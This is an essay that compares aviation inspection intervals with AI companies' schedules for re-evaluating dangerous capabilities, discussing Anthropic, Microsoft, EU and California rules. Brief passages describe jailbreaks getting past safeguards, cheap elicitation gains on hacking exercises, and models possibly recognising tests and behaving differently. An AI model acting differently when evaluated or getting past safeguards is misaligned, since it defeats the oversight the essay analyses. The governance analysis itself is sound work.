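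In 2023, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed published results on prompting, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and methods for choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

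Those estimates describe models that are several generations old. Each applies to a particular benchmark, so multiplying the gains together would exaggerate the total. They still show why a compute trigger also needs a calendar limit. A fivefold gain from better prompting is equivalent to more than two doublings of compute, yet OpenAI's old doubling rule would not have counted it.

More recent experiments have measured the gains directly by taking one model and changing what surrounds it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl, Xu and colleagues considered an attacker with an openly available model and a small budget. The attacker could let the model make more attempts, give it more steps per attempt, refine its prompts, reorganise its workflow or train it on its own successful solutions. With eight hours of computation on one high-end chip,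 the researchers raised the model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to the starting point. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, that computation cost $24.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues measured the effects of small-scale fine-tuning and longer reasoning separately. They took an open model that had scored about 27% on a 30-question mathematics competition and fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the score to 50%. Then, without changing the weights again, they made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish, which raised the score to about 57%. The second gain is only two questions, so its exact size means little. The fine-tuning gain is much larger, although a fine-tuned copy is strictly a new model.

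In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested larger models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Raising the budget for an attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. A user needs no technical skill to get this improvement, only money for a longer run. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million tokens would therefore have become a worse guide to what users could do as tokens got cheaper.

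Attackers also learn how to get past a model's safeguards. When someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, it may work on every running copy of that model, much as storage affected both engines of a parked 737. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep meeting its recommended standard of protection against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, but can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". Unlike corrosion, this kind of ageing can be reversed, because a developer that controls access to its model can block a jailbreak after finding it. A developer that has released the weights for public download doesn't have that control over the copies.

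A mechanic can learn something new by repeating last year's inspection, because the part has changed. Evaluators of an AI system with unchanged weights have to update their tests to cover what users and attackers can now do, because they would learn almost nothing by repeating the old ones.

### The dates now in force

Several companies and governments have put calendar limits into their rules for advanced AI. The rules differ in what a company has to produce by the deadline and in how easily it can avoid or move that deadline.

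| Rule | Usual deadline | What the company must produce | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's framework, February 2026 | Six months | A benchmark check for signs of dangerous capabilities | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 | Six months | An updated report on each of its most capable models | Three, including no change in the model since the last report |
| California's SB 53 | Three months | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Another reasonable schedule of the company's choosing |
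| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Three to six months | A public report on risks across its models | None stated |

The clearest response to gains after training is the six-monthly check in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The check uses benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, to decide whether a model needs a deeper assessment. The framework does not require each check to use newer tools or larger budgets than the last, although a check that uses neither can hardly serve its purpose.

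Under the February 2025 version, Microsoft would also repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. Since the revision, it does so only after a material change to a deployed model's risk profile, such as giving users the ability to fine-tune it. Microsoft wrote in the change log that the purpose was to match emerging industry standards. Only the lighter check is now scheduled, so if it misses an improvement, there is no scheduled deeper assessment to catch it.

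Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most advanced models on the market, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

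Under Measure 7.6, signatories update the report when they have reason to think something has seriously undermined the justification. For their most capable models, they also update it at least every six months, which is about the period the outline of future development covers. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

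A company might claim the exception for an unchanged model because nobody has altered the weights, even though outsiders have found much better ways of using it. Other parts of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* guard against this. Signatories must allow a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and for people getting around safeguards. They must also monitor the model after release, and the suggested methods include bug bounties and watching public forums and known malware. It is still debatable whether better prompting by outsiders counts as a change in the model's capabilities.

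California's SB 53 requires certain AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Internal use matters because a developer's own staff and systems may work with a model for months before the public sees it.

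Because of the word "any", this provision sets a date for passing on assessments but doesn't require a new one each quarter. A developer may also replace the three months with another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may have no way to tell how often a company has looked for new risks.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The reports are due whether or not it has released a new model, and they cover all its released models and some that only its staff use. Between reports, the company publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither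 condition covers an older public model that has become more dangerous because of better tools, so the regular report is the main protection in that case.

Each Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic waits the full six months between reports, the newest information in one report can be about seven months old when the next comes out. Anthropic used all 30 days for its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

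### Whether a fixed date is arbitrary

A six-month limit does not correspond to any particular change in a model, so a company may have to retest a model that has barely changed, or wait until the set date to retest one that changed the week after it passed. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, makes this objection to an early draft of the EU code. The draft called for reports every six months on whether companies follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. The paper argues that this schedule is "not risk-based" and would take safety researchers away from more useful work. It proposes that companies update their reports when they judge that a model's risk profile has changed in a major way.

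Experts who spend weeks confirming an old result can't spend those weeks testing a new model, and a deadline can lead to hurried work. Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline and said that the extra time had improved them. For both AI systems and aircraft, a calendar limit works best where the check is inexpensive compared with the harm it might prevent. Checking a pair of engine valves, for example, cost $510.

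But a company can respond to a major shift only after noticing it. A developer knows when it changes its own model, but it can't learn from its training logs that an outsider has written a better scaffold or discovered a jailbreak, so someone has to check. The company would also decide whether a change was important enough to require a retest, which it would have to pay for. A calendar deadline requires no estimate of effective compute and no agreement about what counts as a major shift. Anyone who knows when the last report came out can work out whether the next one is late.

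Exceptions weaken that advantage. A company can't easily dispute that six months have passed, but under the EU code it can argue that its model has not changed, and under California's law it can propose a different schedule. A company can also change a deadline it set for itself, as Anthropic did when it extended its deadline from three months to six. The US annual inspection is stricter because an owner who misses it has to stop flying, whereas none of the four AI rules in the table automatically takes a model out of service when a report is late.

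Meeting the date also doesn't ensure that the company finds what is wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August Risk Report disclosed this lapse, which lasted eleven months. A search for new capabilities might have missed it because the fault was in the safeguards, so a regular review of everything was a reasonable way to find it. Eleven months is nearly twice the longest gap that Anthropic now allows between reports, so at least one report would now fall within a lapse that long. The reviewers would still have to check the safeguards to find it.

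The choice of six months over five or seven is somewhat arbitrary, but the general length depends, as with any calendar limit, on an assumed rate of change. Suppose that better tools and prompts improve a fixed model each year as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would. Six months of improvement is then equivalent to doubling the compute. If the yearly improvement rises to the equivalent of a sixteenfold increase, six months is equivalent to a fourfold increase, and the company would have to retest every three months to keep the change to a doubling. Similarly, Aloha's 15,000-hour interval looked cautious only at the rate of flying that Boeing had assumed.

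## "Whichever comes first" as a rule for combining limits

A part or an AI model with more than one limit needs a rule for which one applies when they fall due at different times. In aviation, the work is usually due at whichever limit the aircraft reaches first.

An inspection is due at whichever limit comes first because each limit guards against a different process, and slow progress in one doesn't slow another. Suppose engineers allow a wing fitting 5,000 flights between inspections because of fatigue and 24 months because of corrosion. An aircraft that makes only 1,000 flights in those 24 months has used a fifth of its fatigue allowance and all of its corrosion allowance. At that rate it would take ten years to reach 5,000 flights, and the fitting would be corroding the whole time. Averaging the two figures would also be a mistake, because it would put the aircraft only 60% of the way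 to an inspection that is already due.

For an aircraft flown at a steady rate, the time to the next inspection is:

months until due = the smallest of (hour limit ÷ hours per month), (cycle limit ÷ cycles per month) and (calendar limit in months)

The calendar limit is therefore the longest possible time between inspections, however the aircraft is flown. All the counts restart at zero after an inspection, but this is safe only if the mechanic looked for every kind of damage the limits are based on. A mechanic who checked the fitting for cracks but not corrosion has no grounds for restarting the 24-month count.

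### One A320 check at four rates of flying

In 2017 the A320's C check was due at 7,500 flight hours, 5,000 flight cycles or 24 months, whichever came first. Airbus has changed these limits, and each airline has its own approved programme, so an operator today would need to look up its own figures but would combine them the same way. The table applies the 2017 limits to four invented aircraft.

| Aircraft | Use per month | Reaches 7,500 hours | Reaches 5,000 cycles | Check due |
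| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy, longer flights | 360 hours, 150 cycles | 20.8 months | 33.3 months | 20.8 months (hours) |
| Busy, short flights | 300 hours, 250 cycles | 25 months | 20 months | 20 months (cycles) |
| Lightly used | 120 hours, 60 cycles | 62.5 months | 83.3 months | 24 months (date) |
| Parked | None | Never | Never | 24 months (date) |

Dividing 7,500 hours by 5,000 cycles gives 1.5 hours per flight. An aircraft whose flights average longer than that will reach the hour limit before the cycle limit, and one with shorter flights will reach the cycle limit first. The date limit comes before both unless the aircraft flies more than 312.5 hours or about 208 cycles a month.

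Many airliners fly less than that. Boeing's 737NG, which is about the size of the A320, averaged 2,593 hours in 2016, or 216 a month. An A320 flying at that rate in two-hour flights would reach the calendar limit for its C check first, after only 5,186 hours. But it would reach the hours limit first for its A check, which is due at 750 hours, 750 cycles or four months, after about three and a half months. So the limit that comes first can differ between two checks on the same aircraft.

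The limit that comes first can also change partway through an interval. If the busy aircraft in the first row flies for ten months and then goes into storage, its flight hours stop at 3,600 and it reaches the calendar limit first. As with a light aircraft's annual inspection, the overdue work can wait until the aircraft is about to fly again.

### When the later limit governs

Some aircraft tasks are due at whichever limit comes later. Airworthiness directives often use this rule, usually to set the deadline for the first inspection rather than the interval between repeats.

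Suppose an authority learns that a bracket tends to crack after 20,000 flight cycles. It orders a first inspection before the aircraft reaches 20,000 cycles or within 1,500 cycles of the order taking effect, whichever is later. An aircraft with 12,000 cycles can wait until 20,000, because cracks are unlikely before then. An aircraft with 25,000 has until 26,500. Under "whichever comes first", the younger aircraft would need an inspection at 13,500, and the older one would already be overdue when the order took effect. The airline would have to ground it at once, along with every other aircraft in the fleet with more than 20,000 cycles.

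The 1,500 cycles are a grace period during which the aircraft most likely to have cracks keep flying without an inspection, so the authority has to judge that the added risk is small. When it can't, it shortens the grace period or requires an inspection before the next flight, as the FAA did in 2020 for 737s coming out of storage.

### The combined rules for AI models

Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Read literally, the policy requires both, so a test triggered by compute would not cancel a calendar test due the following week. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

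In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three months to six, having found that the shorter period favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The version of March 2025 is closer to the aviation rule. Under it, Anthropic first made a quick assessment of whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. Either of two conditions was enough:

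- The model's performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no metric for how much those methods had improved. Aircraft inspection intervals similarly use months as a proxy for corrosion. The executive responsible for the policy could also order comprehensive testing at any time. Otherwise, a model that met neither condition needed no more tests.

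Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, is worded more loosely. The company was "aiming to" evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it roughly equated with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large, and for every three months of "fine-tuning progress". It is unclear whether the three months include time when nobody is fine-tuning the model. If they don't, this is a use limit expressed in months, and it would not trigger an evaluation when outsiders develop better prompts and tools for an unchanged model.

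The South Korean internet company NAVER came closest to a "whichever comes first" rule in its *AI Safety Framework* (2024). The framework called for assessing the company's most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Training compute could serve as the indicator of performance. The rule covered only the risk of losing control of an AI system. For misuse, such as getting help with biochemical weapons, the framework used a separate procedure with no fixed interval.

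A NAVER press release described the evaluation triggered by a sixfold increase in performance as "extra", which leaves open whether it restarts the quarterly clock. Suppose the company tests a system on 1 January, then tests it again on 15 February because its performance has reached six times the earlier level. The next test is due on 15 May if the February test restarts the clock, or on 1 April if the quarterly schedule stays the same. Restarting is reasonable if the February test was as complete as the quarterly one and used the latest elicitation methods.

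In August 2024, METR described the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as all requiring tests both after significant growth in effective compute and at regular intervals. This overstates OpenAI's commitment, since the passage METR quotes includes a compute trigger and a promise to test as often as needed but does not set a regular interval. By December 2025, METR counted nine of twelve company policies that had some provision on how often to evaluate.

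Anthropic and NAVER have since replaced their combined rules. Anthropic no longer uses a fixed compute multiple to trigger a test. NAVER now assesses each service before and after launch under its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which does not mention three months or a sixfold increase.

### Two clauses, two models

Limits in hours, cycles and months all apply to the same aircraft, but the two clauses in an AI policy may apply to different models. In May 2024 Anthropic explained that it tested a model before deployment if the model had reached four times the compute of the most recently tested one, and that it retested its most capable model every three months. The compute clause applied mainly to new models, including those still in training, while the calendar clause applied to the company's most capable existing model.

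So a company could be up to date on one model and overdue on another. Retesting its released model in March provides little information about a successor in training that passes the fourfold mark in April. Likewise, an airline can't count an inspection of one aircraft as an inspection of another.

The baseline matters too. Suppose a developer releases three models with 1, 3 and 9 units of effective compute and tests only the first. Each later model has three times the compute of the one before, so a rule that compared each model with its predecessor would never require a test. Anthropic compared new models with the last one *tested*, so the third model, at nine times the baseline, would need testing. Airlines likewise count hours since the last inspection.

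The calendar clause helps with models that fall short of the compute trigger. A new model at 3.5 times the baseline could be released without a compute-triggered test, but the three-monthly retest would cover it if it became the company's most capable model. It could still be in public use for weeks before anyone tested it for dangerous capabilities.

### A good interval for an undefined test

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, graded company policies and gave NAVER's rule 90% for evaluation frequency. They read the rule as "whichever is sooner". They wanted NAVER to define "performance", including the tasks used to measure the increase, and to tie the frequency directly to the computation used in development.

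NAVER's 90% for evaluation frequency looks less impressive beside its other marks. It scored zero for showing that its elicitation was as thorough as a real attacker's, and 10% for defining the level of risk that a test should detect. Its overall score for monitoring risk indicators was 23%, and nearly all of that came from evaluation frequency, which carried a quarter of the weight. NAVER had said when it would test but very little about what the test was or what result would count as a failure, much like an airline that sets a 24-month inspection limit but gives its mechanics no instructions.

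By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice lets signatories choose their own trigger points, which they have to justify. Measure 1.2 calls for lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life, defined, for example, by time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer) or affordances (the tools and permissions it has).

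That list includes several changes that a rule based on training compute and dates can miss for months. For example, a developer can give an unchanged model access to a company's internal network without adding training compute or bringing the next test date closer. But the list contains no numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether a test is late without seeing the trigger points the company chose.

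### Which clause comes first

With two numbers in a rule, it is possible to calculate which one will govern. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor *k* is:

months = 12 × ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

The compute clause comes first only if compute grows fast enough to reach the multiple before the date. A fourfold increase in six months is an annual rate of 16-fold. A fourfold increase in three months is an annual rate of 256-fold, and a sixfold increase in three months is an annual rate of about 1,300-fold.

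Anthropic gives two growth rates as an illustration, not for scheduling tests. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, one year would bring two years' growth, or 81-fold. The table applies both rates to the older rules and assumes that NAVER's "performance" means effective compute.

| Rule | Limits | Growth needed for compute to come first | Compute limit reached at 9-fold a year | Compute limit reached at 81-fold a year |
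| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× or 3 months | Over 256-fold a year | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 onwards | 4× or 6 months | Over 16-fold a year | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google and NAVER, 2024 | 6× or 3 months | Over about 1,300-fold a year | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Under the three-month rules, the date comes first at both growth rates, so with smooth growth the compute clause would never have mattered. Anthropic's six-month rule is the only one where the growth rate determines which limit comes first. The date comes first by about a month and a half at ninefold growth, and the compute clause comes first by more than two months at 81-fold growth.

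At recent estimated growth rates, the two limits would be reached at about the same time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its researchers also estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 11- to 14-fold a year, so a fourfold increase would take 6.3 to 6.9 months, slightly longer than Anthropic's six-month limit.

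That margin is too thin to rely on. The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, so a fourfold increase could take from 5.1 to 8.4 months. The efficiency estimate also covers models only up to 2023, and the training computation estimate only up to May 2024, and progress may well have been faster since then. This uncertainty doesn't affect the three-month rules, because even the fastest of these rates takes more than five months to produce a fourfold increase.

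### Why keep a limit that rarely governs

It would be wrong to conclude that the three-month rules could have done without their compute clauses. The calculation assumes that effective compute rises smoothly, but models arrive in steps. Suppose a company tests its best model in January and in February starts training a successor that will finish with nine times the effective compute. The successor reaches the fourfold mark when 44% of its training is done. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, that is day 40, so a test would be due in March, well before a six-month date in July. It would even come slightly before a three-month date in April. (Anthropic warned that a half-trained model's performance may not rise in line with the computation spent so far, so such a test is harder to interpret.)

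The compute clause also protects against a change of pace. The 81-fold figure comes from Anthropic's description of what might happen if AI systems took over much of AI research. At that rate, a company that tested only every six months would find a ninefold change each time, compared with threefold at the slower rate. A fourfold clause would bring the test forward without anyone having to notice the acceleration and rewrite the schedule. An airline that becomes busier gets the same protection from an hour limit it never reached in quieter years.

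### Just under every limit

"Whichever comes first" treats the processes as separate, but sometimes they make each other worse. Corrosion leaves pits in metal, and fatigue cracks start easily at pits. Moisture and repeated flights combined in a similar way in the joints of Aloha's 737. An aircraft at 95% of both its cycle limit and its calendar limit isn't due for inspection, though it may be in worse condition than one that has reached a single limit. Engineers can allow for this by setting each limit shorter than it would need to be on its own.

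The AI rules have the same gap. Suppose six months of better prompts and tools improve performance as much as doubling the training compute. A new model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last one tested, released just before the six months are up, triggers neither clause. With the new prompts and tools, it could perform like a model with nearly eight times the effective compute of the last one tested.

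An alternative is to add up the fractions of each limit used and test when the total reaches 100%. Engineers do something like this for fatigue when a part has been through loads of different sizes. If an AI model's compute grows ninefold a year, it uses up about 13% of a fourfold compute limit and 17% of a six-month limit each month. The total would reach 100% after 3.3 months, compared with six months under "whichever comes first".

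That would nearly double the number of tests, and it assumes that six months of elicitation progress matters as much as a fourfold increase in compute. In 2025 Anthropic said it was still looking for ways to combine the two kinds of improvement in one metric.

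## Condition monitoring and capability indicators

Flight hours, months and effective compute are proxies for the current state of the part or the model. If someone can measure that state easily and often, they can use the measurements to decide when work is due.

An on-condition task doesn't do this. If a mechanic checks a brake's wear pin every 500 flights, the next check comes 500 flights later whether the brake passed easily or only just. With condition monitoring, a sensor reports wear after each landing and the airline changes each brake when its reading reaches a set level, which might take 900 flights on one aircraft and 1,400 on another. (Some older maintenance texts use "condition monitoring" differently, for letting harmless parts fail and tracking the failure rate across a fleet.)

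An airline that schedules brake work by sensor readings loses the benefit of a fixed check, which finds a worn brake even if nobody suspected it. If the sensor sticks at a healthy reading, the work can be postponed indefinitely.

### From exhaust temperature to engine removal

As a jet engine wears, its exhaust gets hotter. Dirt on the compressor blades and wider gaps at the blade tips make the engine less efficient, so it burns more fuel for the same thrust. The manufacturer sets a maximum exhaust gas temperature (EGT), and engineers track how far the engine is from it:

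EGT margin = maximum permitted temperature − temperature expected at full take-off thrust on a hot day

Temperature probes sit in the gas stream in the turbine section. The aircraft's computer records their readings during take-off and in steady cruise, together with the fuel flow, shaft speeds, altitude and outside temperature, and sends the data to the ground. Software there corrects for the conditions, since a hot afternoon raises the exhaust temperature of even a healthy engine. It then compares the result with a baseline for that engine type. Readings from single flights are noisy, so analysts average several flights.

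The shape of the trend suggests the cause. A slow decline in the margin usually means ordinary wear or dirt. A sudden drop may mean a damaged blade, a leaking air valve or a faulty temperature probe. Analysts can check the probe by looking at the fuel flow. A less efficient engine burns more fuel, so if only the temperature has changed, they suspect the probe first.

When the margin or its rate of change passes an alert level, mechanics normally start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They test the probes and wiring, and may wash the compressor, which can recover some of the margin. If that doesn't explain the change, they pass a borescope (a small camera on a flexible tube) into the engine to look at the blades. Depending on what they find, the engine stays in service, with or without more frequent checks, or goes to the workshop.

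Suppose an engine starts with a margin of 60°C and loses 4°C every 1,000 flights. If the airline plans to remove it when the margin reaches 10°C, it will come off after 12,500 flights. If the loss doubles to 8°C per 1,000 flights after the first 5,000, the margin will reach 10°C after a total of 8,750 flights, and the airline will remove the engine 3,750 flights earlier without having to rewrite a schedule.

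EGT margin is a poor indicator of some of the most dangerous faults. The heavy discs that hold the blades can crack from fatigue while the exhaust temperature stays normal, and a disc that bursts can throw fragments through the engine casing. Airlines therefore retire discs after a fixed number of cycles, even if the EGT margin is still good.

### What the FAA asks before a reading replaces a task

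An airline needs the FAA's authorisation to rely on monitoring alone to judge that a system is safe or to change a scheduled task, which the agency calls maintenance credit. *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), an FAA advisory circular, sets out one acceptable way to get this authorisation. Airlines don't need it to use monitoring for extra tasks of their own that don't affect airworthiness.

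The manufacturer, or whoever else holds the design approval, first classifies how serious a failure of the monitored system would be. That classification determines how often the sensors must sample, how much missing data is tolerable, and how accurate and secure the ground equipment must be. The manufacturer sets the alert level in advance, during certification.

The airline then tells its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use the monitoring for credit. It has to name the fleet, explain who receives an alert and how, and train the staff involved. Anyone who declares an aircraft airworthy based on the data needs the appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate. Monitoring can't substitute for a required inspection item, which is a job that a separately authorised inspector has to check.

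If data go missing, the airline may have to do the ordinary manual task instead. The FAA also wants operators without a formal system for auditing their own maintenance to report any fault that the monitoring should have detected but didn't, and any alert that workshop tests failed to confirm.

Airlines can tighten an alert level themselves. In the FAA's example, the manufacturer recommends removing a brake when 2% of its wear remains, but the airline removes it at 5% to avoid a bigger repair bill. To loosen an alert level, an airline has to go through the process for extending intervals, and it can do so only for systems that have certification for credit.

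The MSG-3 process took a long time to accommodate condition monitoring. EASA lists a 1997 proposal to use engine trend monitoring as an alternative to on-condition tasks, but the proposal to integrate aircraft health monitoring into MSG-3 dates from 2018. A 2021 amendment clarified which features of a monitoring system certification staff must approve, and a 2023 paper addressed how to judge whether monitoring is effective. Under the newer logic, analysts first choose a "classic" task as though there were no monitoring. They then ask whether monitoring would fulfil all or only part of that task's purpose.

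Neither the FAA circular nor this sequence sets a maximum rate of missed faults. For engines, SAE's engineering standard *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* expressly leaves open the question "how much mitigation and evidence are enough?", which the applicant and the regulator settle between them.

### Missed faults and false alarms

On 1 April 2009 a Super Puma helicopter crashed into the North Sea after a gear in its main gearbox broke, killing all 16 people on board. The gearbox had magnetic chip detectors, which catch steel fragments in the oil. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that one detector had picked up a particle 36 flying hours before the crash. Maintenance staff did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was deteriorating, and the monitoring gave no further warning. Other magnets inside the gearbox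 had made debris less likely to reach a detector.

In 2016 the same kind of gear failed in a related helicopter in Norway, killing 13 people. The monitoring worked as designed in both helicopters. In 2009 people misread a genuine signal, whereas the 2016 crack grew mostly below the surface and shed too little metal for the detectors to register.

A more sensitive monitor catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, which soon outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose one engine in 1,000 develops a certain fault each month, and the monitor catches 95% of those faults but also flags 1% of healthy engines. Among 10,000 engines, it will find nine or ten real faults a month and raise about 100 false alarms. Roughly ten in 11 alerts are then false, although the monitor sounds accurate. This is tolerable if each alert leads to a quick borescope inspection, but much less so if each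 one means removing an engine. Staff who have seen ten false alarms in a row may also check the next one less carefully.

### What five AI developers watch

Five AI developers' policies contain a capability indicator, the counterpart of an engine reading. The table describes the rules of Microsoft and Anthropic as of 2026, Google DeepMind and G42 as of 2025, and Magic as of 2024. G42 is a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models.

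| Developer | What it measures | What triggers further work | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering | Signs of a dangerous capability, with no published score | Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | A new version of a model that it has already assessed | Meaningful new capabilities or a "material increase in performance" | Google DeepMind |
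| G42 | Public benchmark scores, compared with those of another developer's model | Failure to score below a model already shown to be under the capability threshold | G42 |
| Magic | LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems | A score above 50% | Magic's engineers, who report to its leadership and board |
| Anthropic | No stated measure | Release of a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Anthropic |

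Microsoft's benchmark check leads to a deeper assessment, which rates each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical risk, according to the policy text METR quotes. Microsoft describes those levels qualitatively because it thinks the science is too young for fixed numbers. That is a fair reason to avoid them in the deeper assessment, but a weaker one in the benchmark check, which already produces a number and only has to determine whether the deeper assessment is needed.

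Google DeepMind's rule covers updates to a released model, where fully assessing each small change would be wasteful. The company also sets alert thresholds for its dangerous capability evaluations, intended to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. But an evaluation gives no warning until someone runs it, and whether an updated model is evaluated depends on whether Google DeepMind considers the increase "material".

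G42 compares a new model's scores on relevant public benchmarks with those of another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below the threshold. If the new model scores lower, G42 presumes it is safe. Otherwise it does in-depth evaluations. This saves a smaller developer from repeating a larger one's work, much as airlines share a manufacturer's test data. The presumption fails if better elicitation overturns the finding about the comparison model. It also assumes that the two models have similar strengths and weaknesses. A model trained heavily on biology could score lower than the comparison model on general science questions and still be better at the laboratory work that matters for weapons.

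Magic's trigger is the only one with a public number, and anyone can check it. A coding score above 50% committed the company to building a full set of dangerous capability evaluations into its policy before much further development or public release. This is like an airline writing its inspection procedure only after an engine alert. When Magic published the policy in 2024, 50% was near the best that leading models could do. About half a year later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download, which scored about 66%. A coding score is also reasonable evidence about cyberattacks but poor evidence about biological weapons, another danger that Magic's policy covers.

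Anthropic's phrase can cover any ability, including one that no benchmark measures, which is an advantage over a single coding score. However, nobody outside the company can tell when the condition is met. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a more specific condition, an improvement on automated tests equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute.

### When a benchmark runs out of hard questions

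Benchmarks saturate as models approach a perfect score. A simple model of test scores shows how the information disappears:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *d*)))

Here *a* is the AI model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the questions, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model gets 50% right. Each further unit of ability raises the score, to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%, so the first unit adds 23 percentage points and the fourth adds three. On a 200-question test, the standard error from chance is about 3.5 points near 50% and 1.5 points near 95%. The first gain is therefore more than six times the standard error, while the fourth is only about twice.

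This has happened to the evaluations as well as to the quick indicators. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities without writing harder tasks. Based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects.

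Three months later, METR (2026) based a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It added a few tests of its own. By late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure.

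An index that combines many benchmarks of different difficulty keeps rising after individual benchmarks saturate, because the harder ones still measure improvement. Epoch AI designed an index of this kind, and Anthropic calculates its own version. The scale of such an index depends on assumptions about how much harder one set of questions is than another.

If an engine's temperature gauge were stuck at the top of its scale, mechanics would treat the reading as missing and inspect the engine. Developers should likewise treat a saturated benchmark score as missing and run the full evaluation. This works only while the full evaluation still has tasks the model can't do, and METR's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that developers can no longer count on that.

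A high score may also be easier to interpret than a low one, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### METR's November 2026 review

Anthropic has one numerical early-warning threshold. It concerns the automation of AI research, which could produce more capable models faster than anyone can prepare safeguards. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions, as set out in the July 2026 policy. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research rather than to more computing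 power or other inputs.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, states that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of research ability had saturated.

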